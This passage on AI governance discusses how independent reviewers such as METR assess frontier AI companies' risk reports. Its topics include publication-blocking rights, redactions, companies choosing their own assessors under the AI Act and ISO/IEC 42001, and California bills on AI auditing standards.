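Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. METR (2026), which worked on Mythos 5.2 without payment, thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but expressed uncertainty.

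A company's right to block publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism, and readers can't tell whether this has happened. Anthropic reduced the problem in the spring by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said then that it wanted companies to keep only the right to redact, and the terms of its November review of the August report came close to that.

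Redactions are harder to judge from outside. Some are sensible, because a full account of how a company monitors its models would help people evade the monitoring. METR addresses the problem by stating whether its conclusions depend on anything the company removed, as it does in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies took part voluntarily, so the study provides no evidence about any developer that declined.

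Companies also choose their own assessors when they use standards to show that their AI is safe enough. A provider picks its notified body under the AI Act, and a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate picks its certification body. But member states must designate notified bodies and can withdraw the designation, whereas no public authority sets a minimum standard for reviewers of frontier AI safety arguments. OpenAI supports two California bills that would begin to fill this gap, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.
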